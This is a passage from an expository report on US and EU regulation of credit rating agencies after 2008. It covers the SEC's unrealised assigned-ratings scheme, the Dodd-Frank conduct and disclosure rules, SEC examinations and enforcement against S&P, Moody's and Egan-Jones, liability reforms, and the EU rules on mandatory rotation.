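The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and allowed 120 days for replies. Its staff reviewed 32 letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. GAO found that several letters favoured the Senate's scheme but slightly more opposed adopting any of the alternative models.

The trade press reported less support. American Banker's *Industry Pans Ratings-Assignment Board but Top Alternative Looks Flawed* identified only two sympathetic letters, from the small rating agency Morningstar and from AFSCME, a union of public employees. It missed at least one more, from Americans for Financial Reform (2011), a coalition of over 250 consumer, labour and investor groups. The coalition urged the SEC to let issuers keep paying for ratings of structured securities but stop them from choosing the agency.

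S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which had about 94% of structured ratings, predictably opposed the scheme. Investors' opposition probably hurt it more, because the scheme was meant to protect them and would have given them most of the seats on the board. The Investment Company Institute (2011), whose member funds managed $12.9 trillion, said assignment might confuse investors and weaken competition. SIFMA reported that its investor members shared the concerns of its issuers and underwriters.

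The Institute mainly objected that investors would start with only one rating, since an issuer could not seek a second until the assigned agency had finished. It also asked how a new agency could qualify for assignments if the board awarded them on past performance, and warned that if only a few agencies qualified, the board might be afraid to expel a bad one.

These objections are reasonable, but fund managers restricted to highly rated bonds may also have preferred generous ratings. Nothing in the Institute's letter shows that this influenced its position. In the same letter, the Institute asked for tougher legal liability for the agencies, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted them to stay lenient.

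The Council of Institutional Investors (2011), whose members included pension funds and held more than $3 trillion, endorsed no particular payment model. It wanted agencies to earn their fees gradually, over the average life of the bonds they rated and according to how well the ratings performed. This would change the agencies' incentives but still let issuers choose who rated their bonds.

The smaller agencies also disagreed with each other about assignment. Morningstar's president, Robert Dobilas, told American Banker that investors' guidelines too often required ratings from the three largest firms. He thought assignment would force investors to rewrite those guidelines, which would have helped Morningstar. DBRS stood to gain in a similar way, but it wrote one of the letters most hostile to the idea.

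### The staff study of 2012

The SEC missed its deadline for the study. Four days after the deadline, SEC chair Mary Schapiro met Democratic senators Al Franken and Charles Schumer to discuss the study (Butler, 2012, *Meeting with Senator Al Franken and Senator Charles Schumer*). The staff published it on 18 December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study set out the costs and benefits of three options: creating an assignment system, modifying Rule 17g-5, or paying agencies differently. It recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss them.

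The staff raised three main doubts about the Senate's scheme. Issuers could still shop for ratings by buying more after they received the assigned one. Some agencies might decline to take part. Even if most agencies joined, the market might work much as before.

The first doubt arises because the drafters chose to let issuers pay for a second rating. Another assignment law could forbid paid second ratings or have the board assign those as well, though a ban would create a problem for some investors, who may buy a bond only if a particular agency has rated it. Even the Senate's version would have limited ratings shopping, because an issuer could add a flattering rating to the assigned one but not replace it.

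Americans for Financial Reform supported assignment but pointed out a more troublesome form of ratings shopping. An issuer assigned to a strict agency might withdraw the deal, change the pool of loans slightly and apply again. If one of five agencies in a lottery is lenient, an issuer that accepts the first draw gets that agency 20% of the time. If the issuer can withdraw and try twice more, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Any lottery has this weakness if issuers can withdraw freely. The coalition asked for vigilant oversight, but the board could also send a resubmitted deal back to the agency it was first assigned to.

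Agencies might decline to join any voluntary scheme. DBRS said regulation had driven firms away, citing two Japanese agencies that had given up their American registration for asset-backed ratings and Rapid Ratings, which had stayed out of the NRSRO system altogether. How many agencies would refuse assignments depends partly on whether those outside the scheme could sell additional ratings. Moody's would have little reason to join if it could stay outside and still sell second opinions, as Coffee suggested it might, but staying out would mean giving up the business if issuers could buy only from participating agencies.

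A boycott by the three largest agencies would still have been a serious threat in 2012. During the crisis, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programme for asset-backed securities accepted ratings for most types of these securities only from the big three and DBRS. The threat is weaker now in mortgage securities, where DBRS and Kroll have overtaken S&P and Moody's.

The doubt about how the market would behave applies to any scheme that does not require investors to change their guidelines. If a fund's guidelines require a Moody's rating and the board assigns Kroll, the issuer will pay for both. Dobilas expected assignment to make investors change their guidelines, while the SEC staff feared that it might not. There was little evidence for either view because nobody had tried such a scheme.

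### Endorsement and the board's own conflicts

Critics also feared in their letters that assignment would look like a government seal of approval. SIFMA compared assigned ratings with the bonds of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The bond documents said that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed that it did, and the government later rescued both companies. The comparison is imperfect because a mistaken rating would not oblige the government to pay anyone, but it is a fair warning that investors may ignore a disclaimer.

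The approval an assignment implies depends on how the board chooses the agency. A lottery among all registered agencies would imply little about their quality, but a board that gave more work to accurate agencies would be publicly judging which ones investors should trust. Franken wanted the board to favor accurate agencies because this would reward accuracy. Reducing the appearance of endorsement therefore means giving up some of the incentive to do good work. Any assignment scheme run by a public body would face this problem, and Americans for Financial Reform's suggestion of a non-profit professional body would only partly avoid it.

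DBRS also found a conflict of interest in the board's funding. The board would depend on fees from the agencies it sent business to, so it would have reason to favour those that could pay most. A small levy on issuers would remove this flaw in the Senate's design. Other conflicts are harder to avoid. Investors on the board might own the securities in question, and the rating industry's representative would help decide whether competitors qualified. Recusal rules could deal with individual cases, but DBRS argued that members would have to recuse themselves so often that it would impede the board's work.

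Another objection concerned the wording of Rule 17g-5, which requires arrangers to share data with competing agencies only when the hired agency has an issuer-pays conflict. DBRS argued that an assigned agency would officially have no such conflict, so the arranger would no longer have to share its data. The SEC could have fixed this by amending its rule.

Supporters argued more convincingly for the need for reform than for the details of the scheme. Franken (2011) cited the SEC's own examinations, which had found that every NRSRO had sometimes failed to follow its rating procedures. One agency shared office space with a business that gave investment advice. He called the industry's objections unconvincing but did not answer them individually, and he said he was open to similar proposals. Americans for Financial Reform added that the problem had outlasted the crisis. Some repackaged mortgage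 securities that agencies had rated AAA as recently as 2008 and 2009 had already fallen to CC or D.

The coalition also explained that assignment should cover only structured securities because their complexity gives an agency many more opportunities to adjust its analysis in the client's favour than an ordinary company's bond does. The Brookings article on incomplete rating reform also favours this limit. The Investment Company Institute objected that special treatment would make all structured securities look risky. Corporate bond ratings performed better through the crisis, which supports the narrower scheme. Such a scheme would also disturb less of the market if it failed.

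### The roundtable and the second attempt

The SEC held its roundtable on 14 May 2013. According to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable*, the three panels discussed assignment, unsolicited ratings and other alternatives to issuer payment. Carrier Management (2013) reported that more than 25 experts took part. Franken read an email in which an S&P official hoped to be wealthy and retired "by the time this house of cards falls." Wicker said it was time to move beyond studies.

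S&P's president, Douglas Peterson, replied that the scheme could create new conflicts and be costly and slow to introduce. Scott Garrett, a House Republican, thought the ratings failed mainly because the government had written them into its rules. He called assignment "a tacit endorsement" and wanted the SEC to finish removing ratings from those rules first.

In July 2013, Senators Roger Wicker and Al Franken asked the new SEC chair, Mary Jo White, to adopt whichever proposal, or combination of proposals, would best deal with the conflicts of interest. They no longer insisted on their own scheme. Wicker's office published the letter in *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform* (2013). The SEC has issued no assignment rule since then. Its staff still review the agencies every year, and the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a new report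 in April 2026, but issuers still choose who rates their securities.

In 2019, senators again wrote to the SEC about the agencies' conflicts of interest. In 2020, the SEC's advisory committee voted 16 to 1 to recommend more disclosure and to ask the SEC to explore a bondholder vote on the issuer's choice of agency, but no bondholder vote followed. The committee was probably near-unanimous partly because its recommendations were modest.

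### Explanations for the inaction

The SEC never formally rejected assignment, so it never had to publish its reasons. The objections of agencies, trade groups and investors and the doubts of SEC staff are on record, but how much each influenced the commissioners can only be inferred.

Critics of the agencies tend to blame **industry opposition**. The agencies certainly tried to influence the SEC, whose file, *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study*, lists four meetings with S&P between September 2011 and May 2012. But it also lists four with Franken between December 2011 and July 2012, so access alone cannot explain the result. The rise in Moody's shares suggests that investors thought the scheme would cut its profits, which gave it a strong motive to lobby, but the rise does not show that lobbying changed the negotiators' minds.

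Investors' lack of enthusiasm probably mattered more than the rating agencies' opposition, because a regulator can more easily overrule firms defending their income than the investors it is trying to protect. Mutual funds opposed the assignment scheme and pension funds were neutral, so the SEC's commissioners could not claim that investors were asking for it. The Investment Company Institute also gave the commissioners a respectable reason to wait by suggesting that the other new rules should operate for at least a year before the SEC reconsidered the scheme.

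The Dodd-Frank Act itself supported the fear that the SEC would seem to endorse ratings if it assigned agencies, because the Act required regulators to remove ratings from their rules. If the SEC had assigned agencies while deleting references to their ratings, it would have had to explain why the two policies were consistent. It could have argued that investors would keep using ratings whatever the rules said, so the ratings should be honest. But Garrett's objection was simpler, and he could point to work that Congress had clearly required.

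**Doubts about legal authority** are well documented but explain less of the outcome. GAO reported in January 2012 that SEC staff were still reviewing what the law allowed, which would depend on the model. One designer of an alternative model thought existing law was sufficient, while another expected to need new legislation. The Senate's scheme had the strongest legal basis because section 939F named it as the default. DBRS suggested that forcing issuers to deal with an agency they had not chosen might violate the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and due process. DBRS did not develop the argument, and no court has ruled on it.

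DBRS also argued that the board would breach the ban on SEC regulation of rating methods, since it would judge how well those methods worked. But Congress had written that ban and had also passed the law telling the SEC to consider a scheme with this feature. The conflict called for careful drafting but was a weak reason to do nothing.

The cost of the board is the least reliable part of the opponents' case. The estimate of $300 million to $400 million came from the American Securitization Forum, a trade group that opposed the scheme. DBRS defended the figure by noting that FINRA, which supervises American brokers, had collected $428.6 million in regulatory fees in 2010. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and the board would have overseen ten at most. Even $400 million would have been only 0.035% of the value of the mortgage securities that private issuers sold in 2006, though it would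 have been a much larger share of the shrunken market of 2012. Start-up funding was a more practical problem, because the Senate's text let the board charge agencies but provided no money for its first staff and studies.

Americans for Financial Reform expected opponents to describe the costs in great detail, and noted that costs are often much easier to quantify than benefits. A modest reduction in the losses from another crisis would pay for the board many times over, but nobody could say how much assignment would reduce those losses.

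**The SEC's workload** was heavy because Dodd-Frank required nine sets of rules on rating agencies alone. By January 2012 the SEC had issued three final rules, which covered only part of that work. DBRS wrote in 2011 that a lack of money had also delayed the SEC's new Office of Credit Ratings. This explains why the study was late and why the SEC put compulsory rules ahead of an optional one with no deadline, but it cannot explain why the SEC adopted no payment reform for more than a decade.

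**Fading public attention** may explain the later years, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. The study appeared more than four years after the worst of the crisis, when private issuers were selling few new mortgage securities and nobody faced an urgent problem with their ratings. By January 2012, some designers of the other payment models had already told GAO that they had little reason to keep developing their ideas, because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to consider them. The SEC had not yet contacted the designers. GAO recommended that it do so, and in March SEC staff met several outside experts, including Joseph Grundfest, who had helped to develop the proposal for investor-owned agencies.

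## American rules on conduct, disclosure and liability

While the SEC put off a decision on assigned ratings, it wrote the other rules on rating agencies that the Dodd-Frank Act required. These rules let issuers keep choosing and paying their agencies, but were meant to protect analysts from commercial pressure and make poor ratings easier to notice. Other parts of the Act made agencies easier to sue.

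The SEC proposed the main rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014. According to the SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), the last took effect on 15 June 2015, almost five years after the Act became law.

### Separating analysts from sales staff

An agency may not issue or maintain a rating if anyone who helps determine it or develop the method behind it also sells the agency's services or lets sales considerations influence the work. An earlier rule barred analysts from negotiating fees. Both rules address rating catering, in which an agency adjusts its ratings to please issuers. The agency still earns more by doing so, but the people who decide the rating should have no part in winning the business.

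In their January 2025 report, SEC staff described a small agency where this separation failed. A senior sales and marketing employee talked to an analyst about the need to take certain actions on numerous ratings. The agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting at short notice to act on those ratings. The staff concluded that the employee had sought to influence the ratings, which the rule forbids. The agency disagreed but accepted that such conversations could look improper. Its independent directors sent the employee a warning letter, ordered more training and strengthened the compliance staff.

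In a similar case in 2017, S&P gave the issuer of a mortgage security preliminary feedback that contained a calculation error. After the error came to light, commercial staff spent several days pressing the analysts to give a rating consistent with that feedback. The SEC found that the volume and urgency of the commercial staff's messages had made them participants in the rating. S&P paid $20 million in 2022 to settle the case, less than 1% of its ratings revenue that year.

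The ban covers sales staff who interfere, but an agency can still influence its analysts through pay and promotion. In 2023 examiners found that a small agency rewarded analysts for producing ratings quickly, regardless of quality, apparently to serve sales goals. The agency ended the practice, but a year later the examiners still found weaknesses in its controls. The SEC can also exempt a small agency from the ban if separating sales and ratings work would be impractical.

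### Methods, boards and departing analysts

Before the crisis, S&P held back a stricter mortgage model partly to protect its market share. The 2014 rules make that harder. An agency's board must approve its rating methods, and the agency must apply any material change to existing ratings as well as new ones within a reasonable time. If it finds a significant error in a method, and the error may change current ratings, it must promptly publish a notice on its website.

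These rules control how an agency adopts a method but not whether the method is sound, because the law still bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. If a board approves a lenient method and the analysts follow it consistently, the agency has complied. Publishing a method also makes it easier for arrangers to design pools to suit it.

Another SEC rule bears on the unexplained adjustments that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings. If a model is a substantial part of rating an asset-backed security, and the final rating differs materially from the model's result, the agency must record why. In the January 2025 report, examiners found that one large and one medium-sized agency had failed to do so. The medium-sized agency argued that its model was not a substantial part of the process, but the examiners disagreed after reading the file and interviewing the analysts. The written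 record helps examiners spot invented reasons, but the agency's analysts still decide how large an adjustment to make.

The Act also requires at least half of an agency's board to be independent, and an independent director's pay may not depend on the agency's business performance. The board must oversee the agency's rating procedures, conflicts of interest, internal controls and pay policies. Directors with no stake in quarterly sales are supposed to resist managers who want to loosen standards. But the examiners found a small agency whose board had skipped its annual review of pay. At another, independent directors had sat in on rating committees, although the agency had no procedures for the conflicts this could create. Directors also depend on managers for most of their information, so independence alone may not help them recognise a bad mortgage model.

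When an analyst leaves a rating agency to work for a firm it rates, the agency must review any ratings of that firm the analyst worked on in the previous year. If a conflict of interest influenced a rating, the agency must correct it or explain publicly why it still stands. This rule may discourage analysts from doing obvious favours for a future employer shortly before they leave. But an analyst who wants to work for a bank, and doesn't yet know which one, has reason to rate them all generously, and the review would cover only the bank that hires the analyst. The agency also has a reason not to find problems, since it is reviewing its own work and they would embarrass it.

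### Published records and a website for rivals

The disclosure rules depend on outsiders to detect poor ratings. Each agency must publish standard statistics showing how often its ratings changed and how many of the debts it rated defaulted. It must also publish the history of individual ratings, although it can wait 12 months before disclosing an action on an issuer-paid rating and 24 months for other ratings. The agency must accompany each new rating with a form that describes the method, the quality of the data and how sensitive the rating is to the agency's assumptions.

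Researchers can use these records to compare agencies, but it can take years to judge ratings of a new product this way, because it may have no defaults until the next slump. The records can also be incomplete. Examiners found that, for several years, one large agency had omitted a significant number of ratings in one category from its published histories.

Private letter ratings receive little of this scrutiny. An agency has to give the form only to those who can see the rating, so rival agencies, researchers and most investors never learn what the agency assumed. In January 2025, the SEC staff wrote that such ratings were multiplying as private lending grew. Egan-Jones and Kroll issued most of those that insurers used.

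Disclosure before a deal closes could do more good. Before the crisis, outside firms checked samples of mortgages for the banks that bought them. Clayton, the largest of these firms, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that 28% of the loans it examined in 2006 and early 2007 failed to meet the required standards, and that the banks accepted 39% of those loans anyway. Issuers and underwriters of asset-backed securities must now publish the findings of any such review they obtain, and the reviewer must certify its work to the agencies that rate the deal. These rules give rating analysts information they previously lacked, but only if the issuer or underwriter hires an outside reviewer.

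Part of Rule 17g-5 is meant to expose rating shopping and catering. Since June 2010, an arranger that hires an agency to rate a structured security has had to post all the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other NRSROs can log in and use the data to produce unsolicited ratings. The hired agency must keep a list of the deals it is working on so that its rivals can find the data. This allows a rival to publish an A, for example, before investors buy a security that the hired agency has generously rated AAA.

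Few agencies have used the website in this way, mainly because nobody pays them to. They face the same free-riding problem as investor-paid agencies. The rule may also raise their costs, because an agency that opens the data on ten or more securities in a year must promise to rate at least 10% of them. If each rating costs $100,000, an agency that looked at 200 securities would have to produce 20 ratings, at a total cost of $2 million. The SEC added this condition to stop agencies from collecting competitors' data without rating anything, but it also discourages them from searching many deals for the few bad ones.

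A rival agency also has commercial reasons not to publish an unsolicited rating. The arranger may hire it for another deal next month, so a harsh rating could cost it future fees. The rival is also more likely to make a mistake than the hired agency, because it sees the documents but cannot question the arranger. Agencies have sometimes published critical comments on deals they were not hired to rate, which is cheaper than producing a full rating and monitoring it for years.

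The website therefore addressed the lack of data but not the lack of payment. GAO's designation model would have provided the same access and let bondholders direct a fee to any agency. The SEC also limited the rule's reach. Its *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists temporary exemptions for deals sold only outside the United States.

### Annual examinations

The Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and required it to examine every NRSRO at least once a year. Examiners check, among other things, whether an agency follows its own methods, how it manages conflicts of interest, how it is governed and how it handles complaints. They read a sample of rating files, recommend changes and can refer serious cases to the SEC's enforcement lawyers.

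The January 2025 report lists 25 findings at eight of the ten agencies. Examiners classed three of them as material, meaning that the conduct could have undermined the quality or objectivity of a rating or might have been fraudulent. One was the sales employee's conversation with the analyst. In another, an analyst at a large agency voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself, held a new committee and eventually dismissed the analyst. In the third, a medium-sized agency left out a method it should have used in rating one borrower. Several committees reviewed the rating over about five years before anyone noticed.

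Earlier examinations found more widespread problems. Carrier Management reported that in 2013 one large agency and five smaller ones had failed to follow their own methods, and four smaller agencies had not separated analysis from business. The shorter list in 2025 may reflect improvement, but examiners choose different files and concentrate on different risks each year, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

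Some of the conduct they have found closely resembles catering. GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* describes an agency that delayed downgrading several structured deals to give the issuers time to restructure them and avoid the downgrade. Outsiders could not have detected the delay from the published ratings, which stayed the same.

Examiners cannot judge whether a rating was right, and the SEC warns that registration is not a "seal of approval". The annual reports also don't name the agencies, so an investor who reads about the sales employee cannot tell which of the four small agencies to avoid. This weakens the reports' effect on reputation, which the agencies describe as their main reason to be honest. Agencies can also fail to act on recommendations. In 2022 the staff told a small agency to improve its checks on data and new transactions. They found its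 response inadequate in 2023, and by the end of the 2024 examination it had done nothing more.

### Enforcement

Serious violations can lead to fines, suspension or loss of registration. By September 2024, according to its list of orders, the SEC had brought at least one case involving every registered agency except Japan Credit Rating Agency. The main cases were:

| Year | Agency | What the SEC found | Sanction |
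|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Egan-Jones | False statements about its experience | Loss of two registrations |
| 2015 | S&P | Fraud in commercial mortgage ratings | Over $58 million and a one-year suspension |
| 2015 | DBRS | Less monitoring of ratings than it had claimed | Nearly $6 million |
| 2018 | Moody's | Weak controls over mortgage models and unclear rating symbols | $16.25 million |
| 2020 | Morningstar | Analysts who sought business from issuers | $3.5 million |
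| 2022 | Egan-Jones | Conflicts of interest | About $2.1 million |
| 2022 | S&P | Sales staff who pressed analysts | $20 million |
| 2024 | Six agencies | Failure to keep staff messages | About $49 million |

The S&P case of 2015 concerned ratings issued after the crisis. To rate a commercial mortgage security, an agency divides the income from each property by the payments due on its loan. Suppose a property earns $1.2 million a year and its loan requires payments of $1 million, but S&P cautiously assumes payments of $1.3 million. The ratio is then 0.92. If analysts instead use the average of the two payment figures, the ratio rises to 1.04, so the loan looks safer and the AAA tranche needs a smaller cushion.

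In 2011 S&P switched to this kind of average without telling investors. The Los Angeles Times' *S&P settles charges tied to ratings of mortgage-backed securities* (2015) reports that New York and Massachusetts accused it of changing its criteria on eight deals to win business. S&P received an anonymous complaint about the new calculation in January 2011 but, according to Mondaq's *S&P receives a one-year suspension for MBS ratings misconduct*, failed to investigate it adequately. S&P later withdrew its ratings on two of the deals and reviewed the others. According to the legal blog SEC Actions, it then announced that the remaining ratings were consistent with its definitions, again without mentioning the change.

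S&P was then shut out of the market. It tried to return in 2012 with new criteria, according to an SEC order quoted in NYU Law's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services*. This time the SEC found that S&P had exaggerated how strict it was, partly through a misleading article about how tranches it rated AAA would survive a slump like the Great Depression. The episode suggests that investors can punish an agency when they discover a problem quickly, but that the agency can respond by pretending to be stricter than it is.

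The SEC (2015) announced that S&P would pay more than $58 million, plus $19 million to the two states. S&P admitted that the method it disclosed in 2011 did not match the one it used, and accepted a one-year ban on rating new securities of that type. The part of the settlement covering the 2011 ratings came to $42 million, including about $6 million in returned fees. An agency that expected to earn $6 million by cheating and to pay $42 million if caught would profit on average if its chance of being caught was below about 14%. The ban and the loss of business made the penalty considerably heavier, and probably deterred others more than the fine did.

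The 2024 cases matter because much of the best evidence about the crisis came from internal emails. If staff now discuss clients on personal phones and the agency keeps no copy, examiners will struggle to find similar messages about market share. The SEC's willingness to bring cases also varies. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports that the SEC brought 22% fewer actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026 than in the previous year.

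### The 10% rule and Egan-Jones

Since 2007, an SEC rule has barred an NRSRO from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC reasoned that such a client could exert substantial influence over the agency by threatening to leave.

The rule would not have protected the large agencies from the arrangers of mortgage securities. If 12 arrangers had supplied 80% of Moody's structured finance business in equal shares, and that business was 53% of its revenue, each would have accounted for about 3.5% of revenue. An arranger could put considerable pressure on the managers of a mortgage ratings group while supplying much less than a tenth of the agency's revenue. In practice, the rule mainly restricts small agencies, which the SEC has wanted to encourage.

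The SEC dealt with this problem by exempting Kroll and Morningstar while they moved from subscriber payment to issuer payment, because a few arrangers dominated the commercial mortgage market the two firms were trying to enter (SEC, 2026). It extended both exemptions twice to give the firms time to find other clients. The SEC was in effect letting new agencies depend heavily on a few issuers so that these agencies could compete with the old ones.

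Egan-Jones had long been the best-known rating agency paid by investors, but it now also sells private ratings. In 2008 it falsely told the SEC that it had rated 150 issuers of asset-backed securities and 50 governments. In January 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for both categories and allowed it to reapply after 18 months. *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC* reported that it was the first agency to lose NRSRO status in this way.

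The SEC brought a second case in 2022, against Egan-Jones and its founder, Sean Egan. It found that in 2018 the firm had kept rating a client that supplied at least 10% of its revenue, and that in 2019 Egan had taken part both in marketing to another client and in determining that client's rating. The firm and Egan settled without admitting or denying the findings. Investment Executive reports penalties of $1.7 million for the firm and $300,000 for Egan, and the law firm Norris McLaughlin adds that the settlement barred him from determining or monitoring ratings.

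In late 2025 Egan-Jones asked for an exemption from the 10% rule. An insurance company had requested so many additional ratings before the end of the year that it would exceed the limit. The SEC refused on 23 March 2026. It said that the rule was unlikely to hold back Egan-Jones's growth, because the firm had known about the rule since 2007, already had a varied business and had called the request unusual.

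The SEC also noted that Kroll and Morningstar had published their commercial mortgage ratings, often beside those of other agencies, while Egan-Jones usually showed its private ratings only to the client. This is the SEC's most convincing reason, because a large client is more dangerous when nobody else can check the rating. The client was an investor rather than an issuer, but this offered limited reassurance, since insurers may welcome generous ratings because of their capital rules. Egan-Jones criticised the decision (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026).

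On the same day, the SEC opened a proceeding on Egan-Jones's application to regain the two registrations it had lost in 2013. In its *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the SEC questioned when the agency had begun rating the kinds of debt those registrations cover. It also doubted the validity of the certifications from large investors, who must state that they have used an applicant's ratings for at least three years. Given what annual examinations had found, the SEC asked whether the agency had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity.

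Egan replied that more than 10% of the firm's employees worked on compliance and governance, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). Both sides argued in writing and under seal. On 12 August the SEC declined the application. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to address any concerns and that its existing registrations for banks, insurers and companies were unaffected. It can therefore continue to issue NRSRO ratings in those three categories, including private ratings. The case shows that the SEC can keep an agency out of a market without judging its ratings, but that refusing an application does little to restrict the agency's existing business.

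### Free speech and fraud claims

Before the crisis, investors rarely won lawsuits against rating agencies. The agencies argued that the First Amendment protects ratings, like newspaper editorials, as opinions on matters of public concern. A Colorado school district tested this argument by suing Moody's, which it had not hired, over a negative comment on its bonds. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999.

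The First Amendment argument is weaker when an agency helps to create a security and shows its rating only to selected buyers. In a 2009 case brought by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors, a federal judge in New York held that the amendment did not protect ratings given to a limited group. The parties settled in 2013 before trial. By the judge's reasoning, private letter ratings have the least legal protection, although they are the hardest for outsiders to examine.

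Even without a free-speech defence, a fraud claim is hard to prove. Because a rating is an opinion, an investor usually has to show that the agency did not believe it, and an analyst who convinced himself that a security deserved a AAA rating has not lied. In federal securities cases, the investor must also set out specific facts suggesting intent or recklessness before gaining access to the agency's internal documents.

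The Dodd-Frank Act eased this requirement. An investor can now meet it by giving facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security, or to verify the facts it relied on with a competent source independent of the issuer. This is better suited to careless ratings, because the investor no longer has to show at the outset that the agency disbelieved its own grade. But the duty covers only the facts that the agency's own method uses. If the method ignores whether borrowers told the truth about their incomes, failing to check their incomes may not count. The investor must still prove the rest of the fraud claim, including that the rating caused the loss. (The European Union instead gave investors a direct claim against agencies that break its rating rules.)

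State law has sometimes offered a better route. CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, sued over the AAA ratings of complex investments it had bought for $1.3 billion. It claimed negligent misrepresentation, which does not require proof that the agency lied. California courts let the case proceed, and S&P and Moody's eventually paid CalPERS a total of $255 million. The case took more than six years, and few investors could afford to litigate for that long.

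### Ratings in offering documents

Congress tried to go further by making agencies liable for ratings in the documents that issuers file when they sell securities to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an accountant or other expert who agrees to be named in such a document can be liable for a misleading statement in it, and the investor does not have to prove intent. To escape liability, the expert must show that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. SEC Rule 436(g) had exempted NRSROs from this liability. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption with immediate effect.

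An issuer now needed an agency's written consent to include its rating, and the large agencies refused to give it. Refusing made financial sense. Suppose an agency earns $0.5 million for rating a $500 million deal and faces a 1% chance that a court will hold it liable for $50 million of losses. Its expected liability is $0.5 million, which equals its whole fee, before legal costs.

Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out of their documents, but another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. The agencies would not let them use the ratings, so public sales of these securities stopped. On 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would take no action against issuers that left the ratings out. The relief was to last six months, but in November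 the SEC extended it without a time limit, as GlobalCapital's *SEC Extends No-Action Rule On 436g Indefinitely* reported.

The exemption for agencies is still gone, but the liability rarely applies because issuers keep ratings out of the documents that would trigger it and investors receive them separately. The agencies succeeded in avoiding liability because a market that depended on ratings could not stop while they negotiated, and Congress had provided no transition. A phased rule with a cap on damages might have given them less reason to refuse consent. The SEC could also have held firm to see whether a smaller agency would consent, but this would have kept lenders out of the public market while the economy was weak.

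### The Justice Department settlements

The largest payments came under a 1989 statute that lets the government seek civil penalties for fraud affecting federally insured banks. Congress passed it after many American savings banks collapsed. The government has ten years to sue and needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under this law over mortgage securities and CDOs rated between 2004 and 2007, seeking about $5 billion.

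The government argued that S&P had lied when it told investors that its ratings were independent and objective, so it did not have to prove that a AAA rating was a false opinion. S&P replied that such statements were "puffery", too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, even though the industry defended issuer payment by pointing to its reputation for independence. A federal judge rejected S&P's argument in July 2013.

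S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half of which went to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, S&P admitted that its decisions about when to test and introduce updates to its CDO model had depended partly on the effect on its relationships with issuers. It also admitted that by 2007 some of its staff knew that many of the loans behind mortgage securities were delinquent and likely to cause losses, while S&P kept issuing and confirming high ratings. S&P did not admit breaking the law. It withdrew its allegation that the government had sued in revenge for the 2011 downgrade of federal debt.

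Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017, before the Justice Department filed a suit. It agreed to pay almost $864 million, of which $437.5 million was a federal penalty and the rest went to 21 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some AAA ratings than the one it had published, and had not told the public, but it admitted no violation of law. It promised to keep its commercial and rating staff separate and to have its chief executive certify compliance for at least five years.

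The admissions are better evidence than a payment alone, because a company may settle even a weak case against it to avoid a trial. S&P's statement confirms that commercial concerns affected its models as well as individual ratings. But the payments came too late to be a strong deterrent. Moody's paid about 1.2 times its 2007 net income, ten years later. At a discount rate of 8%, that was worth about $400 million in 2007, or seven months' profit. Neither settlement required any executive to pay, so the managers who had pursued market share could keep the bonuses it had earned them.

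## European rules on rotation, second ratings and supervision

American rules let an issuer choose its rating agencies, decide how many to hire and keep them as long as it liked. The European Union also kept the issuer-pays model, but in 2013 it restricted some of these choices. For example, the seller of a structured security must now hire at least two agencies, and for one type of security it must change agencies after four years.

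### Three regulations and one supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 on credit rating agencies* (2009) required agencies to register and follow rules on conflicts of interest, methods and disclosure. Registration is commercially valuable because European banks, insurers and funds can generally use only registered agencies' ratings to meet regulatory requirements.

A second regulation, in 2011, gave the job of registering and supervising agencies to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU body created after the financial crisis. ESMA can check that an agency uses rigorous methods and tests them against experience. Like the SEC, it cannot decide whether a method or a rating is right.

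ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015), its advice to the European Commission, concluded that regulation had improved how agencies were run. Several agencies had appointed independent directors for the first time. But ESMA had also found that at one or more agencies, analysts tested the models they used, although an independent team was supposed to review methods. At another agency, a member of the review team had worked on one government's rating for over a year without the agency's controls detecting it.

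The European Union's third regulation on rating agencies, *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013*, followed the European debt crisis, so part of it concerns ratings of governments. Agencies must review these ratings at least every six months and announce them on scheduled Fridays outside trading hours, and they must not give governments policy advice. The rest deals mainly with conflicts of interest and the dominance of the three largest agencies.

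### Mandatory rotation

Article 6b of the 2013 regulation limits how long an agency can rate re-securitisations, which are securities built from tranches of other structured securities (for example, CDOs of mortgage tranches). An agency may rate new re-securitisations of assets from the same originator, such as a mortgage lender, for up to four years. It must then stop rating new ones for as long as the contract lasted, up to four years, but it can keep monitoring those it has already rated.

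EU rules already made agencies rotate their analysts, but a new analyst still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Lawmakers therefore decided to rotate the firms too, which they also expected to help new agencies find clients. Issuers can be reluctant to change agencies voluntarily because investors may take the change as a sign of trouble.

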